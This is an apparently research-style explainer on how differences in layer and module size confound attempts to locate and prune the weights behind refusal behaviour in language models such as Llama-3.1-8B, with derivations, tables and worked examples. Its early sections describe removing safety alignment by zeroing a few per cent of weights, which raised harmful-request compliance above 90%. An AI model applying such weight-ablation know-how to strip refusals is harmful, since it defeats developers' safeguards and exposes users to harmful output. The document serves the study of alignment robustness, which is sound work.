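# Layer Size as a Confound in Locating and Editing Safety-Related Weights

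## What is being measured, and how much layers differ in size

A language model is a neural network that computes its output using billions of stored numbers, called weights, which training adjusts. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and some researchers try to locate the weights responsible for this behaviour. They usually score every weight by how much the behaviour depends on it, select the highest-scoring few per cent, and then zero, freeze or edit those weights to see what changes. If the model stops refusing but otherwise works, they call the selected weights a safety region and often say where in the network it lies.

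In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) isolated about 3% of the weights in Meta's Llama-2 chat models. Zeroing these weights raised the share of harmful requests the models answered from 0 to over 90%, while slightly reducing their general ability.

The layers of a network differ in size, which complicates claims about where safety-related weights are located. A layer that holds a quarter of the weights will supply about a quarter of a random selection. Layer size is therefore a confound, a second possible cause of a pattern that a researcher attributes to safety. To tell the two causes apart, the researcher has to know each layer's size in the unit the study counts, which varies between studies.

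### Blocks and modules

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width, which is 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, an eight-billion-weight model that Meta released in 2024. The list passes through a stack of transformer blocks, 32 in this model. Each block has an attention part, which lets the calculation for one token draw on earlier tokens, followed by an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network), which transforms each token's numbers separately.

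Nearly all of a block's weights are in seven matrices, and "module" means one of these. In attention, the query and key matrices determine how strongly one token draws on another, the value matrix produces the content that passes between them, and the output matrix maps the result back to the model's width. In the MLP, the gate and up matrices each expand 4,096 numbers to 14,336. The model passes the gate matrix's output through a smooth function, multiplies the result element by element with the up matrix's output, and uses the down matrix to reduce the product to 4,096 numbers.

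Attention runs in parallel copies, called heads. In the original design, every query head has its own key head and value head. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head. This is done to save memory, because a model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) reports that this takes 512 KiB per token in the original LLaMA 7B, which has no sharing, and 56 KiB in Qwen2.5-7B. Sharing also shrinks the key and value matrices but leaves the query and output matrices at full size, so the attention modules are no longer all the same size.

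### Masks, refusals and utility

A mask is the set of weights or neurons that a researcher selects to zero, freeze or edit. One test of the resulting model is its attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that it answers instead of refusing. Wei and colleagues measured this rate on 100 harmful instructions and counted an attack as successful when the response lacked the key phrases of a refusal. They tested the model under normal use, with manipulated sampling of the output, and with adversarial strings appended to the request.

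This kind of phrase-matching rule counts gibberish as an answered request, so the rate means little without a utility test. To measure utility, Wei and colleagues report average accuracy on six standard question sets covering reading comprehension, inference, common sense and school science.

Some studies edit models to install refusal rather than remove it. In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) do this by zeroing parts of a model. They detect refusals with a trained classifier, count refusals of harmless requests, and measure perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text.

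### Three importance scores

The simplest score is magnitude. If $W_{ij}$ is the weight that links input $j$ of a matrix to its output $i$, then

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}|.$$

Magnitude uses no data, so by itself it cannot separate safety from anything else the model does.

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018) designed *SNIP*, which does use data, to thin out image classifiers before training. They attach an imaginary switch to every weight, set to 1 if the connection is present and 0 if it is absent, and compute how fast the network's error changes as the switch starts to turn down. By the chain rule, this rate is the weight times its gradient, where the gradient is the rate at which the error changes with the weight itself. They take the absolute value, divide it by the total over the whole network, which does not change the order, and keep the weights with the largest scores, whichever layers they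 are in.

In the form that Wei and colleagues use,

$$S_{ij} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left|\,W_{ij}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial W_{ij}}\right|, \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = -\log p(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt}).$$

Here $D$ is a set of prompts with responses, which for safety are harmful requests paired with refusals. The product inside the bars is a first-order estimate of how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. Because the absolute value is taken before the average, examples with opposite signs do not cancel. The absolute value also means that a weight whose removal would make refusals more likely can score as high as one whose removal would make them less likely.

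Wanda needs no gradients. It comes from Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, and multiplies the weight's magnitude by the size of its input:

$$S_{ij} = |W_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_j \rVert_2 .$$

$X_j$ collects the values that input $j$ takes over all tokens in some sample text, and $\lVert X_j \rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score includes this norm because large language models have a few internal features about 100 times larger than the rest. A weight of 0.01 on an input of norm 100 scores 1, while a weight of 0.1 on an input of norm 1 scores 0.1, although magnitude alone would rank the second weight higher. Wei and colleagues include only the inputs that occur while the model processes the response.

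Both methods were developed to find weights to prune, so their inventors selected the lowest-scoring weights, whereas safety researchers mostly select the highest-scoring ones. Wei and colleagues also take a set difference, in which they start with the weights that score high on safety data and exclude those that also score high on general-use data. All three scores depend on the scale of the weights, inputs or gradients in a layer, which can itself vary with layer size. Any selection also depends on the comparison group, the set within which a researcher ranks the scores before taking the top share.

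### What counts as a neuron

Papers in this field use "neuron" for at least two things, and the difference changes every percentage that follows.

The word "neuron" sometimes means an activation unit, one of the 14,336 numbers that a Llama-3.1-8B block computes between its up and down matrices. Permanently silencing a unit is equivalent to deleting one row of the gate matrix, the matching row of the up matrix and the matching column of the down matrix, a total of 12,288 weights.

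"Neuron" can also mean a row of a weight matrix. Eswar and colleagues define it as "the weights producing a single output dimension" and count rows in all seven modules. A Llama-3.1-8B block has 43,008 such rows, exactly three times its number of MLP activation units.

Wei and colleagues also use "neuron" to mean a single entry of a matrix. One per cent of the "neurons" in a block can therefore mean about 143 activation units, 430 rows or 2.2 million individual weights, depending on the paper's definition. Findings that safety depends on a small percentage of neurons can be compared between papers only if they use the same unit.

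### Counting the weights in a block

The dimensions of open models are public, so a matrix's weights can be counted by multiplying its dimensions. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* (2024) lists the shape of every matrix in Llama-2-7B. In each block, the four attention matrices are 4,096 by 4,096 and hold 16.8 million weights each. The three MLP matrices map between 4,096 and 11,008 dimensions and hold 45.1 million each. A block therefore has 202 million weights, a third of them in attention. The 3% of weights that Wei and colleagues isolated would be about 194 million in this model, slightly fewer than one block holds, though they are scattered over many blocks.

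Llama-3.1-8B has the same width and number of blocks, but its 32 query heads share 8 key-value heads, and its MLP is wider. The figures below follow from the dimensions in Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and in the configuration file, as tabulated in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026).

| Module | Outputs × inputs | Weights (millions) | Share of weights | Rows | Share of rows |
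|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 | 7.7% | 4,096 | 9.5% |
| Key | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 | 1.9% | 1,024 | 2.4% |
| Value | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4.2 | 1.9% | 1,024 | 2.4% |
| Output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 | 7.7% | 4,096 | 9.5% |
| Gate | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 | 26.9% | 14,336 | 33.3% |
| Up | 14,336 × 4,096 | 58.7 | 26.9% | 14,336 | 33.3% |
| Down | 4,096 × 14,336 | 58.7 | 26.9% | 4,096 | 9.5% |
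| Whole block | | 218.1 | 100% | 43,008 | 100% |

An MLP matrix is 2.7 times the size of the key matrix in Llama-2-7B and 14 times its size in Llama-3.1-8B. In Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), released in October, 32 query heads share 2 key-value heads. Its key and value matrices hold 1.7 million weights each and its MLP matrices 132.9 million each, a ratio of 78. (The reported total of 25.16 billion weights over 52 blocks implies one more attention matrix of about 27 million weights per block, presumably for the model's "gated attention".) The key matrix is about 0.35% of a block, so a method that selected weights at random would rarely pick any from it, and an analyst could easily mistake that for a finding about keys.

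Counting from a configuration file is safer, because descriptions in papers can be wrong. *Mini-Sequence Transformer* first gives the correct MLP width for Llama-3-8B, 14,336, but then gives 13,824 in its text. Eswar and colleagues list Qwen3-8B with 32 blocks and 1,245,184 rows, but the configuration has 36 blocks, which makes 1,400,832 rows. This error does not change each module's share, because every block has the same proportions, but it would distort any claim about what fraction of the whole model a mask covers.

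### Size share and enrichment

A module's size share is the fraction of all candidate items that it holds, and also the fraction of a uniformly random mask expected to fall in it. If 1% of the weights in the blocks of Llama-3.1-8B are chosen at random, about 81% of the chosen weights will be in the MLP (54% in gate and up alone) and fewer than 2% in the key matrices. Someone who did not know the mask was random could accurately describe it as concentrated in the MLP.

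If 1% of the rows are chosen at random, gate and up supply 66.7% of them, attention 23.8% and down 9.5%. Counted by the weights in those rows, gate and up are back at 53.8% and down rises to 26.9%, because a row of the down matrix is three and a half times as long as any other. Both counts correctly describe the same mask. If the candidates are MLP activation units, every mask lies wholly in the MLP, whatever the method.

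The enrichment ratio corrects for this. For a module $m$ with $n_m$ of the $n$ candidates and $k_m$ of the $k$ selected items,

$$E_m = \frac{k_m / k}{n_m / n}.$$

A value of 1 means that the module has exactly its expected share of the mask.

Eswar and colleagues describe refusal in Llama-3.1-8B as "MLP-concentrated" because 77.6% of their top 1% of rows are gate or up rows, while attention accounts for around 15%. They ranked the rows with layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that traces an output score backwards through the network. They measured the 77.6%, but the comparison with size is a recalculation from the model's dimensions. Gate and up rows have a size share of 66.7%, which gives an enrichment ratio of 1.16. For Qwen3-8B, the reported 69.4% and a size share of 63.2% give a ratio of 1.10. Attention in the Llama model has a ratio of about 0.63.

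The mask contains more gate and up rows than chance would explain. They make up 77.6% of its nearly 13,800 rows, while random masks of that size would vary by only about 0.4 percentage points around 66.7%. Still, random selection would produce most of the 77.6%. Converting the mask from rows to weights lowers the gate-and-up share to roughly 65% but changes the enrichment ratio only from 1.16 to about 1.22, which is one reason to prefer the ratio to the raw percentage. The paper's main causal claim does not depend on this percentage, since it rests on a separate comparison with random masks that have the same number of rows in each layer.

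The ratio's maximum depends on a module's size, because a module cannot hold more than all of the mask. Counted by rows, gate and up together can reach at most 1.5, whereas the key matrices could reach 42. A ratio of 1.3 is therefore close to the maximum for gate and up but far below it for the key matrices, so the size share should appear next to the ratio.

The denominator also depends on which weights are candidates. Most studies leave out the embedding matrices, which translate between tokens and numbers at the two ends of the model. Sun and colleagues wrote that the remaining matrices account for around 99% of a large model, but in Llama-3.1-8B, whose vocabulary is four times that of Llama-2, the figure is 87%. By the parameter counts in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google's smallest Gemma 4 model has 2.74 billion weights in embeddings of various kinds and only 1.87 billion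 in its main text-processing matrices. The number of weights in "three per cent" of that model can differ by more than a factor of two, depending on whether the researcher counts the embeddings.

### When size also varies with depth

The blocks of a standard transformer all have the same shape. In Llama-3.1-8B, each block holds 1/32 of the candidates for each of the units above, so a random mask spreads evenly across the blocks. Raw size can therefore explain why a mask favours the MLP over attention in such a model, but not why it favours the middle blocks over the early ones.

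Convolutional networks, the image classifiers for which Lee and colleagues designed SNIP, are different. They slide small filters over a picture and typically use more filters as the picture shrinks. In the version of ResNet-18 for small images, the first layer has 64 filters of 3 by 3 pixels over 3 colour channels, or 1,728 weights. The last convolutional layers have 512 filters over 512 channels, or 2.36 million weights each, about 1,365 times as many. The last of the network's four stages holds three quarters of all convolutional weights, so a random mask selects mostly late-layer weights, which looks like evidence that the behaviour under study sits in those layers.

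Mixture-of-experts models bring the same problem back to language models. They replace the MLP with many parallel MLPs, called experts, and route each token to a few of them. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes 61 layers, of which the first three keep an ordinary MLP and the other 58 have 257 experts each. *Memory Analysis on the Training Course of DeepSeek Models* (2025) takes the ordinary MLP's width, 18,432, from the configuration, which gives each of the first three layers 0.40 billion MLP weights. Each later layer has 11.3 billion. The first three layers make up 5% of the depth but hold 0.2% of the MLP weights, so a researcher who expected them to hold 5% of the safety-related weights would find them underrepresented in almost any mask.

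In DeepSeek-V3, the MLPs of the early and late layers are exactly the same size if we count only the weights that a single token uses. In the late layers, each token passes through 9 experts of width 2,048, for a total width of 18,432, which is also the width of the MLPs in the early layers.

Some newer designs lack this feature. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) has experts in all 40 blocks, which makes MLP size more even across depth. But its modules differ enormously in size. Based on the published dimensions, the experts hold about 545 billion of the model's 552 billion backbone weights, so a mask that selected weights at random would be expected to have about 99% of them in the MLP.

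In hybrid models, the type of module differs from layer to layer. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models have three layers of Gated DeltaNet, which carries earlier text forward in a fixed-size memory, for every layer of standard (full) attention. The 2B model has 18 DeltaNet layers and 6 full-attention layers, according to *dQwen3.5* (2026). *TokenGate* (2026) notes that only the full-attention layers have query and value projections, so fine-tuning restricted to those matrices can change only 6 of the 24 layers. A plot of changes by depth would then spike at every fourth layer, even if the changes had nothing to do with safety. The larger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has the same three-to-one pattern and also has 257 experts per layer, according to *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026). Those experts work out to about 32 billion of its 35 billion weights.

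Layers can differ in size even in a dense model that uses attention throughout. Gemma 4 31B has 50 local layers, whose attention covers only the most recent 1,024 tokens, and 10 global layers, whose attention covers the full context. *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) lists 16 key-value heads of size 256 for the local layers and 4 of size 512 for the global layers, with 32 query heads in both. By these figures, a global layer has 88 million query weights and 11 million key weights, while a local layer has 44 million and 22 million. The global layers also reuse their keys as values, so they have no value matrix. A random mask over this model would therefore select about twice as many query weights and half as many key weights in a global layer as in a local one.

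## How importance scores depend on layer size

A random mask selects weights from each layer in proportion to the layer's size, so most of the selected weights are in large layers. In some networks, however, the average weight-times-gradient importance score is lower in larger layers, so a researcher who ranks all weights together and takes the top few per cent selects mostly from small layers. This can happen even when every layer matters equally to the behaviour under study.

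Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues proved this for a simple class of networks in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (2020). They were trying to explain why methods such as SNIP sometimes prune a network until it stops working. Transformers fall outside that class, but a weaker version of the result holds inside each transformer block, where it relates the scores of some modules but not others.

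### Equal totals in every layer

Tanaka and colleagues call the product of a weight and its gradient the weight's synaptic saliency:

$$S(\theta) = \theta \, \frac{\partial R}{\partial \theta}.$$

Here $R$ can be any single number computed from the network's output, such as the error. SNIP uses the absolute value of this product, whereas the theorem concerns the signed product.

The proof needs a feed-forward network whose activation function $\phi$ is homogeneous, meaning that $\phi(z) = \phi'(z)\,z$. ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero, meets this condition. Take one hidden neuron with inputs $a_k$ and incoming weights $w_k$, so that $z = \sum_k w_k a_k$. Its output $\phi(z)$ travels through outgoing weights $v_i$ to the neurons of the next layer, whose own input sums are $z_i$. By the chain rule,

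$$\sum_k w_k \frac{\partial R}{\partial w_k} = \frac{\partial R}{\partial z} \sum_k w_k a_k = \frac{\partial R}{\partial z}\, z,$$

$$\sum_i v_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial v_i} = \Big(\sum_i \frac{\partial R}{\partial z_i}\, v_i\Big)\phi(z) = \frac{\partial R}{\partial \phi(z)}\, \phi(z).$$

Since $\partial R/\partial z = \phi'(z)\,\partial R/\partial \phi(z)$, homogeneity makes the two right-hand sides equal. The scores of a neuron's incoming weights therefore have the same sum as the scores of its outgoing weights.

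Summing over all the neurons in a hidden layer shows that the weight matrices before and after it have the same total score. Since this holds for each hidden layer, every matrix has the total $\sum_c y_c\,\partial R/\partial y_c$, where $y_c$ are the network's outputs. A layer with a hundred times as many weights as another therefore has a hundredth of its average score.

Some networks add a constant, called a bias, to each neuron's input. Biases count as incoming weights, so in these networks the totals for the matrices alone are slightly unequal. The layer must also be a cut, meaning that every path from input to output passes through it. The law otherwise holds at any point in training and for any data, whether refusals or recipes.

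Tanaka and colleagues tested the prediction on an untrained VGG-19, a convolutional image classifier, using ImageNet images. They plotted each layer's average score against one divided by its number of weights. Scores from SNIP and from GraSP, a related method that also uses second derivatives, followed the predicted straight line. The theorem does not strictly cover either method. When they pruned the network to various degrees, random scoring removed the same share of weights from every layer, so the smallest layer ran out first. SNIP and GraSP removed the most from the layers with the most weights.

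Layer collapse is the extreme case, in which a method removes every weight in one layer although it could have removed weights elsewhere. Nothing can then pass through that layer, so the network can't be trained. A network with $N$ weights in $L$ layers could shrink by a factor of $N/L$, down to one weight per layer, but SNIP empties a large layer well before that point. Rescoring the weights after each small round of pruning delays the collapse, because the remaining weights in a shrunken layer have higher average scores.

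People who prune networks notice layer collapse because accuracy drops suddenly, but safety researchers who select the highest-scoring weights get no such warning. They are selecting the weights SNIP would keep, so their mask contains almost no weights from the largest layers, and this looks like a finding about where safety is located.

### A worked example with two layers

Suppose a network has one layer of 1,000 weights and another of 100,000, and the importance scores in each layer add up to the same total. The average score in the small layer is then 100 times the average in the large one. Suppose also that the scores within each layer follow an exponential distribution, so the fraction above a threshold $t$ is $e^{-t/\mu}$, where $\mu$ is the layer's average.

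A global threshold that selects the top 1% takes 1,010 of the 101,000 weights. With $t$ measured in units of the large layer's average, it has to satisfy

$$1{,}000\, e^{-t/100} + 100{,}000\, e^{-t} = 1{,}010,$$

which gives $t \approx 7.1$. Few weights in the large layer score seven times their layer's average. In the small layer the same threshold is only 7% of the average, and nearly every weight passes it. The mask includes about 931 weights from the small layer (93% of them) and 79 from the large one (0.08%). A random mask would have about 10 and 1,000.

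The enrichment ratio of the small layer is 93, although by construction the two layers are equally important. It also depends heavily on the cut-off:

| Share selected | From the small layer | From the large layer | Enrichment ratio of the small layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 976 | 9,124 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 931 | 79 | 93 |
| 0.1% | 101 | 0 | 101 |

In the last row, a pruning method that kept only the selected weights would have caused layer collapse.

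The makeup of the mask depends on the assumption that scores are exponentially distributed. If the scores are instead log-normal, with a standard deviation of 2 in their natural logarithm, the tails are much heavier and more weights in the large layer reach high scores. With the same totals and the same 1% cut-off, the mask has about 416 weights from the small layer and 594 from the large one. The enrichment ratio of the small layer is still 42, but most of the mask now lies in the large layer, so a researcher would describe it quite differently.

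### What carries over to transformers

No single matrix in a transformer is a cut. Each attention block and each MLP adds its output to its input through a skip connection, so information can pass around it. The layer-by-layer argument therefore fails at the first skip connection.

Marcotte, Gribonval and Peyré (2025), in *Transformative or Conservative?*, give a reason to doubt that another argument could restore the equal totals. They looked for quantities that stay constant while a network trains by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps. If two matrices always had equal signed totals, the difference between their sums of squared weights would be such a quantity. For a class of residual image classifiers, they proved that no conserved quantity (other than a constant) depends only on the two weight layers on either side of a skip connection. Their theorem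 does not cover transformers, but transformers have the same kind of skip connection.

Within a block, some pairs of weight matrices can be rescaled without changing what the model computes. If we multiply every value weight by a positive number $c$ and divide every output weight by $c$, attention produces content that is $c$ times larger and the output matrix shrinks it by the same factor, so the model's output is unchanged. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) gives three such pairs for Llama-style models: value with output, query with key, and up with down. Query and key can be rescaled this way because attention uses only their product. The same holds for up and down because the MLP multiplies the up matrix's output by the gate signal and applies no nonlinearity to it.

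Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, show what any symmetry of this kind implies for gradients. If the error $\mathcal{L}$ does not change when matrix $A$ becomes $cA$ and matrix $B$ becomes $c^{-1}B$, then its derivative with respect to $c$ is zero. At $c = 1$ this gives

$$\sum_{ij} A_{ij}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A_{ij}} \;=\; \sum_{ij} B_{ij}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial B_{ij}} .$$

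Each side of the equation is the rate at which the error changes as all the weights in one matrix grow by the same percentage. Making every value weight 1% larger has the same effect as making every output weight 1% larger, so the two rates must be equal.

For query and key, *Your Query Is My Key* (SS, 2026) derives a stronger identity between whole matrices, for one attention head without position information, and confirms it numerically to about 14 decimal places. Summing the diagonal entries on each side of that identity gives the equation above. Llama models encode position by rotating the query and key vectors, which rules out some of that identity's symmetries. Plain rescaling is still a symmetry, as Kim notes, because rotating the vectors does not change their lengths.

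With grouped-query attention, the value and output matrices have equal total importance scores but different averages per weight. In Llama-3.1-8B, four query heads share each value head, so rescaling one value head requires rescaling four slices of the output matrix to compensate. This symmetry makes the total scores equal within each group, and therefore equal for the two whole matrices. The output matrix has four times as many weights, so its average score is a quarter of the value matrix's. The ratios below are derived from the identity and the model's dimensions, not measured.

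| Pair | Weights per block (millions) | Ratio of average signed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Value and output | 4.2 and 16.8 | 4 to 1 |
| Key and query | 4.2 and 16.8 | 4 to 1 |
| Up and down | 58.7 and 58.7 | 1 to 1 |
| Gate | 58.7 | no partner |

Llama-2-7B has no sharing, so all three pairs have a ratio of 1 to 1. Muse Glimmer 30B shares far more heavily, and its ratio of value to output would be 16 to 1 if the model does not normalise the values.

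The unit of counting matters here too. If a study adds up the scores in each row, value and key keep their fourfold advantage. The average down row also has 3.5 times the signed score of the average up row, because the two matrices have equal totals but down has 4,096 rows and up has 14,336. A study that counts activation units avoids this difference, because a unit's up row and down column have equal sums.

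High cut-offs magnify even a fourfold difference in averages, which is far smaller than the hundredfold difference in the worked example. This example includes only the value and output matrices and assumes that their absolute scores also have equal totals. With exponentially distributed scores, a global top 1% would take 99.95% of its weights from the value matrix, which holds only 20% of the weights in the two matrices. With the log-normal scores used earlier, the value matrix would supply about 60%. Either calculation could lead to a report that "safety sits in the value matrices", even if the scores had nothing to do with safety.

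### Where the identity stops

That last calculation needed an assumption because the identity applies to signed scores, and safety researchers use absolute ones. A matrix with two weights scoring +3 and −1 has a signed total of 2 and an absolute total of 4. A second matrix with weights scoring +10 and −8 has the same signed total but an absolute total of 18. The identity only gives the two matrices the same lower bound on their absolute totals, since an absolute total can't be smaller than the magnitude of the signed one. It doesn't constrain the tails of the score distributions, which determine which weights are in the top 1%.

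Evidence from image classifiers suggests that absolute scores can depend on layer size even when the theorem fails. Batch normalisation rescales each neuron's input to a standard spread, so multiplying all the weights entering a neuron by the same number does not change its output. The signed scores of those weights therefore sum to zero, which breaks the original conservation law. Yet when Tanaka and colleagues scored a VGG-19 with batch normalisation, a layer's average SNIP score was still inversely proportional to its size, so the signed law cannot be the only reason for the pattern. Adding up the absolute scores in each module of a transformer would show whether they behave the same way.

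This problem also arises in some transformers that normalise the query and key vectors before comparing them. The overall scale of either matrix then no longer affects the output, so Kunin and colleagues' argument for this kind of symmetry implies that the signed scores of each matrix sum to zero. The two totals are still equal, but the ratio of four to one becomes zero to zero. The identity still holds for the value and output pair, which does not depend on this normalisation.

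If a model adds biases to its queries, keys or values, these biases scale along with the weights, and the total should include their scores. If a study scores only the matrices, the two sides will differ by the bias terms.

The gate matrix cannot be rescaled against another matrix, because SiLU, the smooth function that follows it, is not homogeneous. Doubling the gate weights changes the shape of the signal as well as its size, so rescaling another matrix cannot undo the change. *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for gated MLPs, where only the up and down matrices keep the symmetry. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gate matrix holds 27% of each block's weights, and the symmetry does not constrain them. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, adds that ungated MLPs with GELU, another smooth function, lose even the symmetry between up and down.

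The identity predicts that a global threshold on weight-times-gradient scores will tend to favour the value projection over the output projection, and the key projection over the query projection, in Llama-3.1-8B. The argument doesn't link attention with the MLP, so it doesn't predict whether the mask as a whole favours attention, the comparison papers more often report.

### Magnitude and Wanda scores

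Biswas (2026) points out in *Input-Layer Starvation* that magnitude does not obey the conservation law, because the conserved quantity is a gradient-weighted score. Magnitude depends on layer shape because of how networks are initialized. Developers fill a network with random weights before training, and common schemes, such as Xavier and Kaiming, make these weights smaller in wider layers to keep signals at a steady strength. Under both schemes, the variance of the weights is inversely proportional to the layer's width, so a layer four times as wide starts with weights half as large. When Tanaka and colleagues pruned an untrained VGG-19 by magnitude, the widest layers lost all their weights first.

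Width and size can come apart. In Llama-3.1-8B the query matrix has four times as many weights as the key matrix, but both have 4,096 inputs, so a recipe that looks only at the number of inputs would start them at the same scale. The down matrix has exactly as many weights as the up matrix but 3.5 times as many inputs, so its weights would start about 1.9 times smaller. (This is an illustration, since developers of large language models often choose initial scales by other rules.)

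Training can then reintroduce a dependence on layer size. During gradient flow in a simple fully connected network, the sum of squared weights changes at the same rate in every layer. If training adds much more to these sums than they had at the start, the layers end up with similar sums, so the average squared weight in each layer becomes inversely proportional to the layer's size. Tanaka and colleagues saw VGG-19 move towards this pattern while learning to classify small images.

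Large language models probably don't do the same, since developers usually train them with Adam or a similar optimizer, which rescales each weight's gradient before each step. Marcotte and colleagues searched numerically for conserved quantities under a simplified Adam, in two-layer linear networks and attention layers, and found none except when every matrix was a single number. The identity for signed scores avoids this problem because it depends on the model's current weights, not on how they were trained.

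Biswas pruned a trained detector of attacks on internet-connected devices, in which ranking weights by magnitude favoured the small first layer of 192 weights. Removing the smallest 80% of weights from each layer separately left this layer with 38, cut 46% of its filters off from the input, and halved the detector's average per-class accuracy score, from 0.542 to 0.271. Removing the same total number of weights with one global threshold lowered the score by only 0.013, because small layers with larger weights kept more of them. Keeping a larger share of a small layer's weights is therefore sometimes useful, and ranking within layers prevents it.

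Wanda scores depend on activation norms as well as weight scale. In a Llama block, the query, key and value matrices share one input, and the gate and up matrices share another. Differences in Wanda scores between query and key therefore come entirely from their weights. The output matrix receives the value vectors mixed by attention, and the down matrix receives the product of the gate and up signals. Either input may be much larger or smaller than the normalised inputs to the other modules, and a global threshold would then select a disproportionately large or small share of that module's weights. Wanda has no direct size effect of the kind that the conservation law produces, because adding more rows of similar weights to a matrix would not change its average Wanda score.

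Rescaling the weights shows how much each score depends on the function the model computes. Multiplying the value weights by $c$ and dividing the output weights by $c$ leaves the model's behavior unchanged, but changes the scores as follows.

| Score | Value weights | Output weights |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | multiplied by $c$ | divided by $c$ |
| Wanda | multiplied by $c$ | unchanged |
| Gradient alone | divided by $c$ | multiplied by $c$ |
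| Weight times gradient | unchanged | unchanged |

Kim establishes the two gradient rows of the table, and the Wanda row follows from Wanda's formula. The output matrix's Wanda scores stay the same because its inputs grow by the same factor that its weights shrink. The same four rows apply to the up and down matrices. Two models that differ only in this rescaling refuse exactly the same requests, but they can give different global masks under magnitude or Wanda, though not under weight times gradient. Sun and colleagues' original version of Wanda ranks weights only within a row of a matrix, where a common factor doesn't change the ranking.

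Kim tested how much rescaling changes importance rankings based on gradients alone, using sentence classifiers. Kim rescaled each model's attention heads, confirmed that the model's predictions were unchanged, and ranked the heads by gradient norm before and after. Across 66 comparisons, the two lists of top three heads had a median overlap of one head. In the most extreme case, the two rankings differed on 4 of the 22 heads to prune, and the pruned models reached 50.92% and 94.84% accuracy.

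These rescalings were deliberate, and natural imbalances are smaller. The balancing factors reported for the eight public models Kim examined imply that the larger matrix in a pair had at most about 1.4 times the norm of the smaller. Those models were sentence and image classifiers without grouped-query attention, so the imbalances in current chat models could be larger.

### Size effects and depth effects

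All blocks in a standard transformer are the same size, so layer size cannot explain an average score that rises or falls from early blocks to late ones. The scale of the weights, activations or gradients can still vary with depth. A global threshold then selects more weights at some depths than at others, which makes the safety-related weights appear concentrated there, just as differences in layer size do.

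Kim's study of how rescaling disturbs further training provides a clean example. In each block $\ell$, Kim multiplied one matrix of every pair by $e^{\lambda \ell}$ and divided its partner by the same number. This left the function and every layer's size unchanged, but the weights in the first matrix of each pair now grew exponentially with depth. A global mask based on magnitude or Wanda would shift towards the value and up matrices of the late blocks, while a mask based on weight times gradient would stay the same.

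Even a small increase in average score from block to block has a large effect on which weights pass a high cut-off. If 32 blocks of equal size have exponentially distributed scores, and the average score grows by 5% from each block to the next, the last block's average is about 4.5 times the first's. A mask of the top 1% of weights across all blocks would then take roughly four fifths of its weights from the last eight blocks, which hold a quarter of the candidates, and fewer than one in a thousand from the first eight. The mask would look strongly localised in late blocks, and its enrichment ratios would show the same pattern, because dividing by size share corrects only for size.

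Size shares can be calculated from a configuration file before computing any scores, but a depth effect has to be measured, for instance by plotting each block's average score for harmful requests and again for ordinary text. If both curves rise in the same way, the rise is not specific to safety. Weight-times-gradient scores need the same check. Rescaling within a pair does not change them, but their totals can differ between blocks, so they can also vary with depth.

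The first three layers of DeepSeek-V3 are by far the smallest, so high average scores there could reflect their size, their position or their role in refusing requests. The later layers are all the same size, so size cannot explain a trend in their scores.

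## Choosing the group in which scores are ranked

To turn importance scores into a mask, a researcher has to decide which weights to rank together. A global threshold ranks every weight in the network together, so the number selected from each module depends partly on any differences in score scale that have nothing to do with safety. The selected weights can therefore be concentrated in certain modules for reasons unrelated to safety. Ranking weights only within each module or row selects the same share from each, whatever the scores, so it cannot show which modules or rows contain more safety-related weights.

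### One set of scores, five masks

Suppose a network has two modules. Module A has two rows of four weights, and module B has four rows of four. The weights have the following importance scores.

| Row | Scores |
|---|---|
| A1 | 21, 15, 14, 4 |
| A2 | 13, 6, 4, 3 |
| B1 | 16, 12, 2, 1 |
| B2 | 10, 9, 3, 1 |
| B3 | 8, 4, 2, 1 |
| B4 | 5, 3, 2, 1 |

Module A holds 8 of the 24 weights, a size share of one third, and module B holds the other 16. The scores in each module add up to 80, so the average is 10 in A and 5 in B. Each rule below selects six weights.

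| Comparison group | Selected from A | Selected from B | Enrichment ratio of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 21, 15, 14, 13 | 16, 12 | 2.0 |
| Module (top quarter of each) | 21, 15 | 16, 12, 10, 9 | 1.0 |
| Row (top quarter of each) | 21, 13 | 16, 10, 8, 5 | 1.0 |
| Fixed count (three per module) | 21, 15, 14 | 16, 12, 10 | 1.5 |
| Whole network, after dividing each score by its module's average | 21 | 16, 12, 10, 9, 8 | 0.5 |

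Only the two weights scoring 21 and 16 appear in all five masks. Depending on the rule, a researcher could report from the same scores that the behaviour is concentrated in A, concentrated in B or spread evenly.

### Ranking across the whole network

A global threshold can select any number of weights from a module, including none, so it is suitable for testing whether safety-related weights are more common in one module than in another. But the result depends on whether scores are comparable between modules.

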